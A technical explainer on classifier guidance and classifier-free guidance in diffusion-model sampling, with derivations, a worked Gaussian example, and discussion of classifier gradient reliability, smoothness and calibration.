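# Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance as ways of adding an objective to diffusion sampling

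## How a diffusion model generates a sample

A diffusion model generates images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing that noise in many small steps. Like other generative models, it learns from a collection of examples, and the aim is to produce new examples that look as if they came from the same source (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). A model trained on photographs of animals, for instance, generates new photographs of animals, with each kind of animal appearing roughly as often as it does in the training set.

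Most users want a particular kind of sample, such as a picture of a corgi or a picture that fits a sentence. They usually get it through guidance, which adds a term at every denoising step to pull the sample towards a target. Classifier guidance takes this term from a separate network that recognises the target, while classifier-free guidance uses the difference between the diffusion model's own estimates with and without the target given. The guided sampler may still only imitate examples, though from a smaller or distorted set. Or the added term may give it an objective that can be replaced while the rest of the sampler stays the same. That would bring it close to retargetable search, a search process that can be pointed at a new goal by changing only the goal. Deciding between these possibilities requires some detail about what happens in a single denoising step.

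### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Training begins by spoiling the data. In the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which gave the DDPM sampler its name, an image goes through a thousand rounds of noising. Round t shrinks the image by a factor √(1 − β_t) and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance β_t, where β_t rises from 0.0001 in the first round to 0.02 in the last. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so there is no need to run the rounds one at a time. The noisy sample x_t follows from the finished sample x_0 in one go:

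x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here ε is a sample of standard Gaussian noise, and a_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to round t. By the thousandth round, √a_t has fallen to about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains. This forward process has no learned parts.

The network receives x_t and t and has to guess ε. Training draws an image, a noise level and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to lower the squared error between its guess and the true noise. The guess cannot be exact, because many different pairs of image and noise produce the same x_t. What minimises a squared error is the mean, so a perfectly trained network would return the average of all the noises that could have led to x_t, weighted by their probability. Call this average ε̂. Putting it in the place of ε and solving for x_0 gives

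expected x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

The model's estimate of the finished sample is the mean of all the clean images compatible with x_t. Under heavy noise, almost every image in the data set is compatible, so the estimate is a blur. It sharpens as the noise falls. A sampler that jumped straight from pure noise to this estimate would return nearly the same blur every time, so it has to denoise in small steps.

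### The score

Guidance relies on a second interpretation of the same network output, in terms of the score. The density of noisy samples at noise level t, written p_t(x), is high where such samples are common. The score is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the sample, ∇ log p_t(x). It has one component per pixel and points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest.

To see how the score relates to the predicted noise, take a single known x_0. Its noisy versions form a Gaussian centred on √a_t · x_0, and the gradient of that Gaussian's log-density is −(x_t − √a_t · x_0)/(1 − a_t), which is just −ε/√(1 − a_t). Averaging over all the x_0 compatible with x_t turns the gradient into the score of the whole population, and it turns ε into ε̂:

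score = −ε̂ / √(1 − a_t)

The score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, times a factor that depends only on the noise level. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) use this identity in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* to include a classifier's gradient in the noise prediction.

Much of the algebra gets lighter in other units. Dividing x_t by √a_t gives a sample x that consists of the unshrunk x_0 plus noise of variance v = (1 − a_t)/a_t. With the score taken in these units too, the expected finished sample becomes

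expected x_0 = x + v · score

The score points from the noisy sample towards the average finished sample. For a given amount of noise, the score is larger when that average is further away.

### A random and a deterministic sampler

Anderson proved in 1982 that a diffusion process run backwards is also a diffusion process. The only unknown quantity in the reversed process is the score, so Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues built a general account of diffusion models on this result in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). They also point out that, with enough data and a large enough network, the model that minimizes the training loss equals the true score at almost every point and noise level. Real networks do not reach that minimum, so it helps to distinguish what exact scores would do from what learned scores do.

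At each step, DDPM, the standard random sampler, uses the network to predict the finished sample, then draws x_{t−1} from the distribution that x_{t−1} would have if this prediction were the real x_0. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* describes the step slightly differently, but *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that the two descriptions are equivalent.

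Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) developed the deterministic sampler to make sampling faster. In *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, they report that a DDPM took around 20 hours to make 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels on a graphics card of the time, while a generative adversarial network (GAN), which needs only one pass, took less than a minute. They write the denoising step as a sum of the predicted finished sample (suitably shrunk), a portion of the predicted noise, and some fresh random noise. The size of the fresh noise can be chosen freely without retraining the network. One particular size reproduces DDPM, and zero gives DDIM, in which the initial noise completely determines the final image. When they ran DDIM from the same initial noise with different numbers of steps, most high-level features of the image stayed the same, often with as few as 20 steps instead of 1000.

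For very small steps both samplers reduce to simple rules. In the lighter units, lowering the noise variance from v to v − δ takes

DDPM: x ← x + δ · score + √δ · z

DDIM: x ← x + (δ/2) · score

where z is fresh standard Gaussian noise. DDIM applies half the push and adds no noise. Subtract its rule from the DDPM rule and what remains is a push of (δ/2) · score together with noise of variance δ. That remainder is one step of Langevin dynamics, an older sampling method, and a small Langevin step leaves a distribution unchanged if the score in it is the score of that distribution. The fresh noise spreads the samples out and the extra half-push gathers them in again by the same amount. With exact scores and no guidance, then, DDPM and DDIM produce the same distribution of finished samples, although they take an individual sample along quite different paths. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free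 Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, take this equivalence as their starting point.

The equality requires the deterministic rule to define a proper flow. Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, notes that the literature on generative models often assumes the equality without checking this condition. He constructs a case in which the densities evolve in a unique and well-defined way but no regular deterministic flow exists from the noiseless end, because the score blows up outside the region where the clean data lie. His sufficient conditions are fairly mild. For data confined to a bounded region, for example, it is enough to stop the process slightly short of zero noise.

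Finite steps and learned scores degrade samples more in practice, as two measures of image quality show. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between generated and real images in the feature space of an image-recognition network, and lower is better. The Inception Score (IS) is high when each generated image is a convincing example of one class and the images together cover all the classes. Dhariwal and Nichol warn that such measures are imperfect proxies for quality, and that a model can get a high Inception Score with little variety within each class.

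On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, DDIM reached an FID of 13.36 with ten steps, while DDPM reached 41.07. With 1000 steps, they scored 4.04 and 4.73. A DDPM variant with larger random noise had the best score at 1000 steps, 3.17, but scored 367 at ten. The stochastic-differential-equation paper by Song and colleagues makes a similar comparison for two ways of scaling the noise. When the forward process shrinks the pixel values as it adds noise, random and deterministic sampling scored 3.24 and 3.59 with 1000 steps, and 3.24 and 3.23 with 2000, so the gap closed. When the process only adds noise, they scored 4.98 and 15.41 with 1000 steps, and 4.88 and 10.54 with 2000, so more than half of the gap remained. The claim that the two kinds of sampling produce the same distribution applies to ideal samplers, and a difference between two real ones may be due only to step size.

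### A label, and an example with exact answers

Now let c be a label, meaning the class, sentence or other condition that the sample should satisfy. Bayes' rule relates the density of noisy samples that carry the label to the density of all noisy samples. In logarithms it reads

log p_t(x|c) = log p_t(x) + log p_t(c|x) − log p(c)

The last term is the normalizing constant, which makes the conditional density add up to one. It depends on the label and has no x in it, so its gradient with respect to x is zero, and

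∇ log p_t(x|c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c|x)

The conditional score is the unconditional score plus the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the label.

The same cancellation is a large part of why these models work with scores. A density over images is a non-negative function divided by its integral over all possible images, and nobody can compute that integral. Luo (2022), in *Understanding Diffusion Models*, contrasts energy-based models, which learn a flexible function and must then normalise it, with score-based models, which learn the gradient instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the advantage as being able to learn the local gradients of the likelihood without evaluating the likelihood itself.

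It is hard to tell whether a sampler produces the right distribution of photographs, because that distribution is unknown. Bradley and Nakkiran therefore use an example where the finished sample is a single number. N(m, s) denotes a Gaussian with mean m and variance s. They draw the label c from N(0, 1), then draw the finished sample x from N(c, 1). The variances add, so ignoring the label, the finished samples follow p(x) = N(0, 2). The label would be a class or a caption in an image model, but here it is also a number, so that everything can be solved by hand, without a network or learning error.

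Adding noise of variance v widens both distributions, to N(0, 2 + v) for all samples and N(c, 1 + v) for those with label c. The score of a Gaussian is minus the distance from the mean, divided by the variance:

unconditional score = −x / (2 + v)

conditional score = −(x − c) / (1 + v)

Suppose the noise variance is 2 and the noisy sample is at 4. The unconditional score is −1, so the expected finished sample is 4 + 2 · (−1) = 2, halfway back to the centre of the data. Given the label 3, the score is −1/3, so the expected finished sample is 3⅓.

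The example also provides a check on the claim about the two samplers. If unconditional samples have variance 2 + v, one small DDIM step multiplies every x by 1 − δ/(2(2 + v)), which lowers the variance by δ. A DDPM step multiplies every x by 1 − δ/(2 + v), which lowers the variance by 2δ, and then adds fresh noise of variance δ. Both samplers end at 2 + v − δ, the correct variance for the new noise level, and both reach N(0, 2) when the noise is gone. Cont's difficulty does not arise here because the score is linear in x and stays finite at every x as v goes to zero.

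What remains is to fix how strongly the label should pull. The guidance scale γ multiplies the difference between the two scores:

guided score = unconditional score + γ · (conditional score − unconditional score)

At γ = 0 the sampler ignores the label, and at γ = 1 it does ordinary conditional sampling. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals the classifier's gradient ∇ log p_t(c|x), so if the models are exact, γ means the same thing whether a separate classifier or the diffusion model supplies the guidance term. Values above 1 extrapolate from the unconditional score past the conditional score. In the case above, with the noisy sample at 4, noise variance 2 and label 3, the unconditional score is −1 and the conditional score is −1/3. Setting γ = 3 gives a guided score of −1 + 3 · (2/3) = +1. Conditional sampling without extra guidance would move this sample down towards 3⅓, but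 the guided step moves it up, away from the label.

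## Guidance by the gradient of an external classifier

In classifier guidance, a separate network estimates the probability of each label from a noisy image. The sampler adds the gradient of the network's log-probability for the chosen label to the diffusion model's score, which leaves the diffusion model unchanged. Dhariwal and Nichol got the method to work on large photographs but credit the idea to others. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had shown in 2015 how a classifier can shift a denoising step, and Song and colleagues had used a classifier with a score model to generate CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class. Each of these two earlier papers is the source of one derivation of the method.

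### Two derivations

The derivation from Song and colleagues uses Bayes' rule on scores, by which the score for samples with label c is the unconditional score plus ∇ log p_t(c|x). The diffusion model supplies an estimate of the unconditional score, −ε̂/√(1 − a_t), and the classifier supplies an estimate of the rest. Samplers usually work with predicted noise, so Dhariwal and Nichol convert the sum back:

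guided ε̂ = ε̂ − √(1 − a_t) · ∇ log p_t(c|x_t)

Any sampler that uses a noise prediction can use this one instead, and DDIM needs no other change.

The derivation from Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues does without scores and starts from a single DDPM step. Given x_t, the diffusion model draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The aim is to find the distribution of x_{t−1} when the finished sample has label c. The forward process adds noise without regard to the label, so once x_{t−1} is fixed, the noisier x_t carries no further information about c. Bayes' rule then gives

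p(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) = p(x_{t−1}|x_t) · p(c|x_{t−1}) / p(c|x_t)

The denominator does not depend on x_{t−1}, so the distribution for the conditional step is the original Gaussian multiplied by the classifier's probability and rescaled to integrate to one.

That product is not a Gaussian in general, and sampling from it exactly is usually intractable. The way round this is to treat log p(c|x) as a straight line near μ, with slope g, the gradient at μ. The logarithm of the product is then, up to a constant,

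−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀ g

Completing the square turns this into −½ (x − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σg) plus another constant. This is a Gaussian with the old covariance and its mean shifted by Σg.

The straight-line approximation is accurate when log p(c|x) has low curvature compared with Σ⁻¹, so that the classifier's gradient hardly changes across the width of one step. Dhariwal and Nichol call this assumption reasonable in the limit of infinitely many steps, where Σ shrinks to zero. In the Gaussian example, where the label c comes from N(0, 1) and the finished sample from N(c, 1), the second derivative of log p_t(c|x) is −1/((1 + v)(2 + v)) at noise variance v. At v = 9, this is −1/110, and for a step of variance 1 the approximation shifts the mean by the gradient g, while the exact shift is 0.991 · g. Near the end of sampling the second derivative approaches −1/2, so the steps there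 have to be much narrower.

The two derivations agree for small steps. In the lighter units, a small DDPM step has variance δ, so a shift of Σg equals δ · g, which is the same shift that replacing the score with score + g gives in the DDPM rule. Only the derivation from scores works for DDIM, because a DDIM step puts all the probability on a single point, and multiplying by p(c|x) and rescaling doesn't move that point.

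### The algorithm

With the DDPM sampler, the procedure is:

1. Choose a label c and a gradient scale s, and draw x_T from a standard Gaussian.
2. Run the diffusion model on x_t to get the mean μ and covariance Σ of the next step.
3. Run the classifier on x_t and differentiate its log-probability for c with respect to every pixel.
4. Draw x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(c|x_t) and covariance Σ.
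5. Repeat from line 2 until t reaches 1, and return x_0.

The derivation evaluates the gradient at μ, while line 3 evaluates it at x_t. These points get closer as the steps get smaller, so this second approximation, like the linear one, becomes more accurate.

The scale s equals the guidance scale γ if the base model is unconditional. If the base model also receives the label as an input, its score is already conditional, and adding the classifier's gradient gives γ = 1 + s. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that guiding an unconditional model with weight w + 1 should in theory give the same result as guiding a conditional model with weight w.

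Dhariwal and Nichol ran their main experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand labelled classes. Their classifier was the downsampling half of the diffusion model's architecture with a pooling layer at the end. They trained it on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images, and cropped the images at random to reduce overfitting. At 256 × 256 pixels, the classifier had 54 million parameters and took 46 GPU-days to train, compared with 554 million parameters and 916 GPU-days for the diffusion model. When they cut the classifier's training from 500,000 iterations to 150,000 and paired it with a diffusion model at an intermediate stage of training, the FID rose only from 6.49 to 6.68.

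### What different scales produced

Dhariwal and Nichol tested both kinds of base model at different gradient scales on 256 × 256 pixel images. They report FID, Inception Score, precision and recall. Precision measures fidelity as the fraction of generated images that fall in the region of feature space where real images lie. Recall measures diversity as the fraction of real images that fall in the region where generated images lie.

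| Base model | Gradient scale s | Guidance scale γ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
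| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The unconditional model with s = 1 and the conditional model without guidance both have γ = 1. With exact networks they would produce the same distribution, but their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94 respectively. Guidance at scale 1 gave the unconditional model a worse FID than no guidance. At this scale, the classifier assigned the intended classes a probability of around 50% on the finished samples, but the samples did not look like those classes. With the label "Pembroke Welsh corgi", for example, scale 1 did not produce convincing corgis. At scale 10 the images were much more consistently corgis, and the classifier's probabilities rose to nearly 100%.

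Dhariwal and Nichol explain the effect of a larger scale by noting that s · ∇ log p(c|x) is the gradient of log p(c|x)^s, and that raising a probability to a power above 1 sharpens the distribution. This explains the change between scale 1 and scale 10, but not the failure at scale 1, where exact gradients would already have produced proper corgis. Either the unconditional score or the classifier's gradient must have been inaccurate, and we can't tell which from the table. The larger scale doesn't correct the error either. At scale 10 the unconditional model comes close to the unguided conditional model in FID, but its recall is 0.44 instead of 0.63, so its images are recognisable but less diverse.

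A conditional model with a moderate guidance scale gave the best FID. It beat BigGAN-deep, which Dhariwal and Nichol call the state of the art on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Guidance lowered the FID from 5.91 to 2.97 at 128 pixels, from 10.94 to 4.59 at 256 and from 23.24 to 7.72 at 512, while BigGAN-deep had 6.02, 6.95 and 8.43 at the same resolutions. Raising the scale above 1 smoothly traded recall for precision. When Dhariwal and Nichol fixed the initial noise and raised the scale from 0 to 5.5, some images changed drastically and others hardly at all.

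"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" also tested strengthening the entire score and reducing the random noise at each step. Both gave blurry images, with low precision and low recall. Strengthening the score is therefore not enough by itself, and the benefit of guidance seems to depend on the direction that the classifier supplies. The scale s that gave the lowest FID was 0.5, 1 and 4 at the three resolutions with 250 random steps, and 1.25, 2.5 and 9 with 25 DDIM steps. It more than doubled when the sampler changed, which would be hard to explain if s only set how much the label should count. It probably also makes up for errors in the gradients and the step sizes.

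### Why the classifier has to be noise-aware

Image classifiers were plentiful in 2021, and it would have been convenient to take one off the shelf. Ho and Salimans count it as a drawback of classifier guidance that this is not possible, since the classifier has to learn from noisy images. The reason lies in what p_t(c|x_t) means. The label belongs to the finished sample, and x_t is compatible with many finished samples, so the probability of the label given x_t is an average over them:

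p_t(c|x_t) = average of p(c|x_0) over the finished samples x_0 that x_t could become

The average weights each finished sample by its probability given x_t. A noise-aware classifier learns this average without computing it. Each training step takes a labelled image, adds noise, and penalises the classifier by the negative log-probability it assigns to the true label. Many different images can lead to the same x_t, and the expected penalty is lowest when the classifier's output for each label equals that label's frequency among them. In much the same way, the denoising network learns the mean of the noises compatible with x_t.

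A clean classifier, trained only on finished samples, computes p(c|x) as if x were already finished. In the Gaussian example, the label of a noisy sample at x has mean x/(2 + v) and variance (1 + v)/(2 + v), so the correct gradient is

∇ log p_t(c|x) = (c − x/(2 + v)) / (1 + v)

For a noisy sample at x = 3 with noise variance v = 9 and label c = 1, the noise-aware gradient is (1 − 3/11)/10 ≈ +0.073, a slight push upwards. The clean classifier's gradient, given by the same formula with v = 0, is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign and is nearly seven times as large in magnitude.

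A finished sample at 3 would most likely have the label 1.5, so moving it down would make the label 1 more probable. But noise with a variance of 9 has a standard deviation of 3, so a noisy sample at 3 may be there mostly because of noise. The finished samples compatible with this noisy sample average 0.55, and its most likely label is 0.27. This is below 1, so the noisy sample should move up.

The error from using the clean gradient accumulates over a sampling run. Suppose DDIM starts at noise variance 100 and uses the clean gradient at every step with c = 1. The guided score is then −x/(2 + v) + 1 − x/2. Early on, typical samples are around 10 in size, and the term −x/2 pulls them in far faster than the noise level falls. Solving the equation gives a final standard deviation of about 10⁻¹¹, so practically every sample ends at 1.31, whereas exact guidance would have produced N(1, 1). The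 clean classifier is perfect on finished samples and its formula extends to any x, so the collapse comes entirely from applying it to noisy samples as if they were finished.

A further problem with real classifiers is that noisy photographs are unlike anything in their training sets. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2023) find that off-the-shelf classifiers tend not to be robust to Gaussian noise. They address this partly by giving the classifier the expected finished sample instead of the noisy one.

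### An accurate classifier can have a useless gradient

Training on noisy images gives the classifier the right target, but sampling uses only the gradient of the log-probability it learns. This gradient can be inaccurate even when the probability is accurate, because two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different gradients.

Suppose that the label has a true probability of 0.5 at every x, so the correct gradient is zero. Let the classifier's estimate be 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000x), which is never off by more than 0.01. The gradient of the estimated log-probability is about 20 cos(1000x), which swings from +20 to −20 over a distance of 0.003. But the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which the classifier's log-probabilities for the actual labels fall short of the true log-probabilities, is only about 0.0001 nats (natural-log units). Cross-entropy, the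 usual training loss for classifiers, equals the KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the classifier, so removing the sine term completely would improve the loss by only about 0.0001.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, had already raised this difficulty, citing a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, show that for almost any labelled data, there are classifiers whose probabilities are close to the true ones but whose log-probability gradients are inaccurate. They require only that the true label probability is differentiable and that some samples carrying the label could also have carried another. They multiply the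 true probability by 1 + h · sin(n · x_1), where x_1 is the first coordinate of the sample, and adjust the other labels' probabilities to compensate. The KL divergence shrinks with the height h, while the error in the gradient is proportional to n · h. As n grows, the divergence goes to zero for both h = 1/n and h = 1/√n, but the squared gradient error does not go to zero in the first case and grows without limit in the second.

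They check this numerically with two labels in 50 dimensions. For h = 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1000 lowered the KL divergence from about 0.002 to about 0.0000002, but the squared gradient error stayed at about 0.343. For h = 1/√n, the squared error rose from about 4 to about 300.

### What smoothness guarantees

Adding noise to the data blurs it, and this makes the true label probability smooth in x. Sahu and colleagues show that the problem goes away if the classifier is equally smooth. Its log-probability must have two continuous derivatives. The gradient and the sum of the second derivatives along the coordinates must stay within limits that the true log-probability also obeys at that noise level. The data must lie in a bounded region, as pixel values do. Suppose that under these conditions the KL divergence at some noise level, averaged over noisy samples, is at most ε² (in this bound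 ε is just a small number and has nothing to do with the noise). Then the squared error of the guidance term, averaged over noisy samples with label c, is at most of the order of

d · ε / ((1 − a_t) · P(c))

where d is the number of coordinates and P(c) is the overall frequency of the label. Logarithmic factors are left out.

The proof uses integration by parts. In a simplified one-dimensional version, let u be the error in the log-probability. If the density of samples is roughly flat, the average of (u′)² equals the average of −u · u″. A small KL divergence keeps u small on average, on the order of ε/P(c), and smoothness limits the size of u″, so the slope u′ must also be small. In the ripple example, u is about 0.02 sin(1000x) and u″ reaches 20,000. The average of −u · u″ is then 200, which equals the mean square of u′, or 20 cos(1000x).

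The dependence on ε cannot be improved. To prove this, Sahu and colleagues take a label that is independent of the data, with probability 1/2 everywhere, and a classifier whose log-odds are 2ε · sin(x/√ε). As ε shrinks, the log-odds oscillate faster but with smaller amplitude, and the classifier meets all the smoothness conditions. Its KL divergence is of order ε² and its squared gradient error is of order ε. They describe the whole bound as optimal up to logarithmic factors, which goes slightly further than this proof, because in higher dimensions their example still varies along a single coordinate and its error does not grow with d. They support the factor d only with a remark about KL divergences between high-dimensional distributions.

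Even the best rate is slow, because the squared error scales as the square root of the KL divergence. Halving the typical error in the gradient can therefore require reducing the divergence sixteenfold. The theorem also applies only when ε is at most P(c)/√2. With a thousand equally common classes, roughly as in ImageNet, the KL divergence must be below 0.0000005 nats. Sahu and colleagues say that some of the smoothness conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. So for classifiers like Dhariwal and Nichol's, the theorem is more useful as a diagnosis than as a guarantee. Where it does apply, the resulting error in the samples is controlled. At γ = 1, ignoring errors from the score and the step size, the KL divergence between the intended and actual distributions of samples is of order d times the average ε over the steps.

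They also tested the resulting advice to choose classifiers for smoothness as well as accuracy. They trained two noise-aware classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both had the same layers, but one used smooth activation functions (GELU and tanh) and the other used activation functions with kinks (ReLU and Hardtanh). Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1% respectively, and their cross-entropies were 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth classifier had smaller gradients and smaller second derivatives. It also guided better, as measured by how often a third classifier, trained separately on clean digits, recognised the intended digit in the samples. This is a single pair of classifiers on an easy data set, but their losses are almost equal, so the loss could hardly have predicted which would guide better.

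### Adversarial gradients

An adversarial example is an image with a change that people can barely see but that makes a classifier assign the wrong label. The standard way to make one is to follow the classifier's gradient. Classifier guidance also follows a classifier's gradient, so Ho and Salimans suggest that it can be interpreted as an adversarial attack on the classifier. This also raises doubts about the evaluation, because FID and Inception Score both depend on an image classifier. If classifiers share weaknesses, guided samples could score well without looking better.

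Ho and Salimans obtained a similar trade-off between FID and Inception Score without a classifier gradient, using the difference between conditional and unconditional score estimates. Their result shows that these metrics can improve without an adversarial attack on a classifier, but it doesn't settle whether classifier guidance is such an attack.

Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could increase the gradient scale by an order of magnitude without obtaining adversarial examples. Their corgi samples support this. If guidance worked as an attack, a larger scale would raise the classifier's probability without visibly changing the picture, but at scale 10 both changed. The diffusion model may prevent an attack here, since its score keeps moving the sample back towards plausible images and the fresh noise in each DDPM step masks very fine patterns. The samples at scale 1 are harder to reconcile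 with this view. The classifier gave a probability of about 50% to classes that the pictures did not visibly belong to, which is the kind of disagreement between classifier and human viewer that Ho and Salimans had in mind. However, this disagreement occurred when the guidance was weak and disappeared when it became stronger.

Kawar and colleagues addressed the worry with adversarial training, the usual defence, which attacks each training image and then trains the classifier to label the attacked image correctly. Earlier work had found that the gradients of classifiers trained this way show recognisable features of the class, whereas those of ordinary classifiers look like noise. Existing robust classifiers were unsuitable for guidance because they were not noise-aware, so Kawar and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each image before attacking it. They stopped each attack as soon as the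 classifier got the label wrong, because heavy noise combined with a full attack could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

They guided a conditional diffusion model on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, and compared the result with no guidance and with an ordinary noise-aware classifier:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
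| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier improved FID only slightly over the ordinary one. It also raised precision and lowered recall, as a larger gradient scale does, so part of the improvement may come from stronger guidance rather than a better gradient direction. The visual evidence is more persuasive. The robust classifier's gradients were much more intelligible, and when shown two images made with the same label and random seed, survey raters clearly preferred the one from the robust classifier.

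However, gradients that look better are not necessarily more correct. The averaged label probability p_t(c|x_t) is the optimum for a classifier trained on ordinary noisy samples. Adversarial training has a different optimum because attacked images have a different distribution. A robust classifier could therefore improve the pictures while its gradient moves further from the one Bayes' rule requires. Kawar and colleagues argue that robust classifiers are more likely to rely on informative features of the data, and this may well outweigh the mismatch in practice.

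### Calibration and overconfidence

Ma and colleagues look at calibration instead. A classifier is well calibrated if the labels to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. They prove that for a sufficiently smooth classifier, a small calibration error indicates a good estimate of the gradient, and they compare several classifiers by calibration error and by the FID of the generated samples. Using an off-the-shelf classifier for the noisier steps and a fine-tuned one for the last fifty gave better calibration than using either alone.

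Their result depends on the smoothness condition. The rippled estimate of 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000x) is almost perfectly calibrated, with an average error of 0.006, but its gradient is useless. Smoothness and ordinary calibration together are not enough either, because the probability has to be accurate at each individual x. A classifier that gave every image the overall frequency of each label would be perfectly smooth and perfectly calibrated, but its gradient would be zero. Sahu and colleagues summarise the proof in these terms, as a statement about estimated densities converging to the true ones, and add that it assumes a density bounded away from zero, which rules out regions where samples are very rare.

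Poorly calibrated classifiers are usually overconfident, which *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies as a cause of weak guidance. The classifier assigns a single label a probability close to 1 too early, while the image is still noisy. Its gradient then vanishes, and the remaining steps amount to unconditional sampling. The paper proposes fine-tuning the classifier with calibration error as part of the objective. Because fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, the paper also develops changes to the sampling procedure that work with existing classifiers.

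With two labels, the gradient of log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the target label, is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. It can therefore vanish as p approaches 1. Suppose that a classifier's log-odds are 5.4 times their true values everywhere, so that it gives 99% where the true probability is 70%. The gradient of its log-odds is also 5.4 times too large, but the factor 1 − p drops from 0.3 to 0.01, so the guidance term is less than a fifth of its proper size. Where the true probability is 30%, the same classifier gives 1%, and the guidance term is nearly eight times too large. An overconfident classifier therefore gives too much guidance when the sample is unlikely to have the target label and too little when it is likely to have it. A larger gradient scale cannot correct both errors, because it multiplies both guidance terms by the same number.

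## Guidance by the difference between conditional and unconditional scores

Smoothness, adversarial gradients and calibration are all problems with the classifier, and Ho and Salimans proposed guidance without one. They were concerned about the extra training, the possible adversarial attack, and the similarity between classifier guidance and GANs, in which a generator learns from the gradient of a second network that evaluates its images. GANs already scored well on FID and Inception Score, so a classifier-guided model might score well only because it was becoming more like a GAN.

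By Bayes' rule, the classifier's gradient is the conditional score minus the unconditional score, so a diffusion model that estimates both can provide the guidance term without a separate classifier. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) uses this difference at every denoising step. When the scores are learned, their difference is not necessarily the gradient of any classifier.

### One network, trained with and without labels

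Ho and Salimans could have trained two diffusion models, one with labels and one without. They chose a single network because that was simpler and added no parameters. The network receives the label as an extra input, and this input can also take a placeholder value, the null label, which stands for "no label". Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw an image x_0 and its label c from the training set.
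2. With probability p_uncond, replace c with the null label.
3. Draw a noise level t.
4. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε.
5. Mix x_0 and ε into a noisy sample x_t at that noise level.
6. Let the network predict the noise from x_t, t and the label, and adjust its weights to lower the squared error.

Only line 2, usually called label dropout, differs from ordinary conditional training. Ho and Salimans describe it as a one-line change of code.

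The network learns both scores because the lowest squared error comes from predicting the mean of the target given the input, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) proves, and here the input includes the label. For the label "corgi", the best output is the mean noise over all corgi pictures compatible with x_t, which gives the conditional score. The null label goes to images picked at random, so the best output for it is the mean noise over all training images compatible with x_t, which gives the unconditional score. If the null label went mostly to landscapes, the network would learn the score of landscapes for it instead.

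Ho and Salimans mention that a model with few classes might not need unconditional training, because the unconditional density is the sum of p(c) · p_t(x|c) over the classes. The gradient of this sum's logarithm is the average of the conditional scores, weighted by p_t(c|x). Computing it takes one network evaluation per class, which is impractical for text. The weights are also hard to obtain, because they are the label probabilities that a classifier would provide, and a score network does not output them directly.

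### Two evaluations per sampling step

In the notation used so far, sampling goes as follows:

1. Choose a label c and a guidance strength w, and draw x_T from a standard Gaussian.
2. Run the network on x_t with the label c to get the conditional noise prediction.
3. Run it again on the same x_t with the null label to get the unconditional noise prediction.
4. Combine them: guided ε̂ = (1 + w) · conditional ε̂ − w · unconditional ε̂.
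5. Compute the predicted finished sample from x_t and the guided ε̂.
6. Use this prediction in an ordinary DDPM step to draw x_{t−1}.
7. Repeat from line 2, and at the last step return the predicted finished sample.

Scores are proportional to predicted noise, so line 4 combines the scores with the same weights as the noise predictions. The weights add up to one, and the unconditional prediction has a negative weight whenever w is above zero. Ho and Salimans explain informally that guidance makes the sample more likely under the conditional model and less likely under the unconditional one. The strength w is used only in sampling, so a user can change it for each image without retraining.

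Other samplers can take the place of DDPM in line 6. For DDIM, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, write it as

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · predicted x_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · guided ε̂

so the guided prediction enters twice, once through the predicted finished sample and once as the noise that remains.

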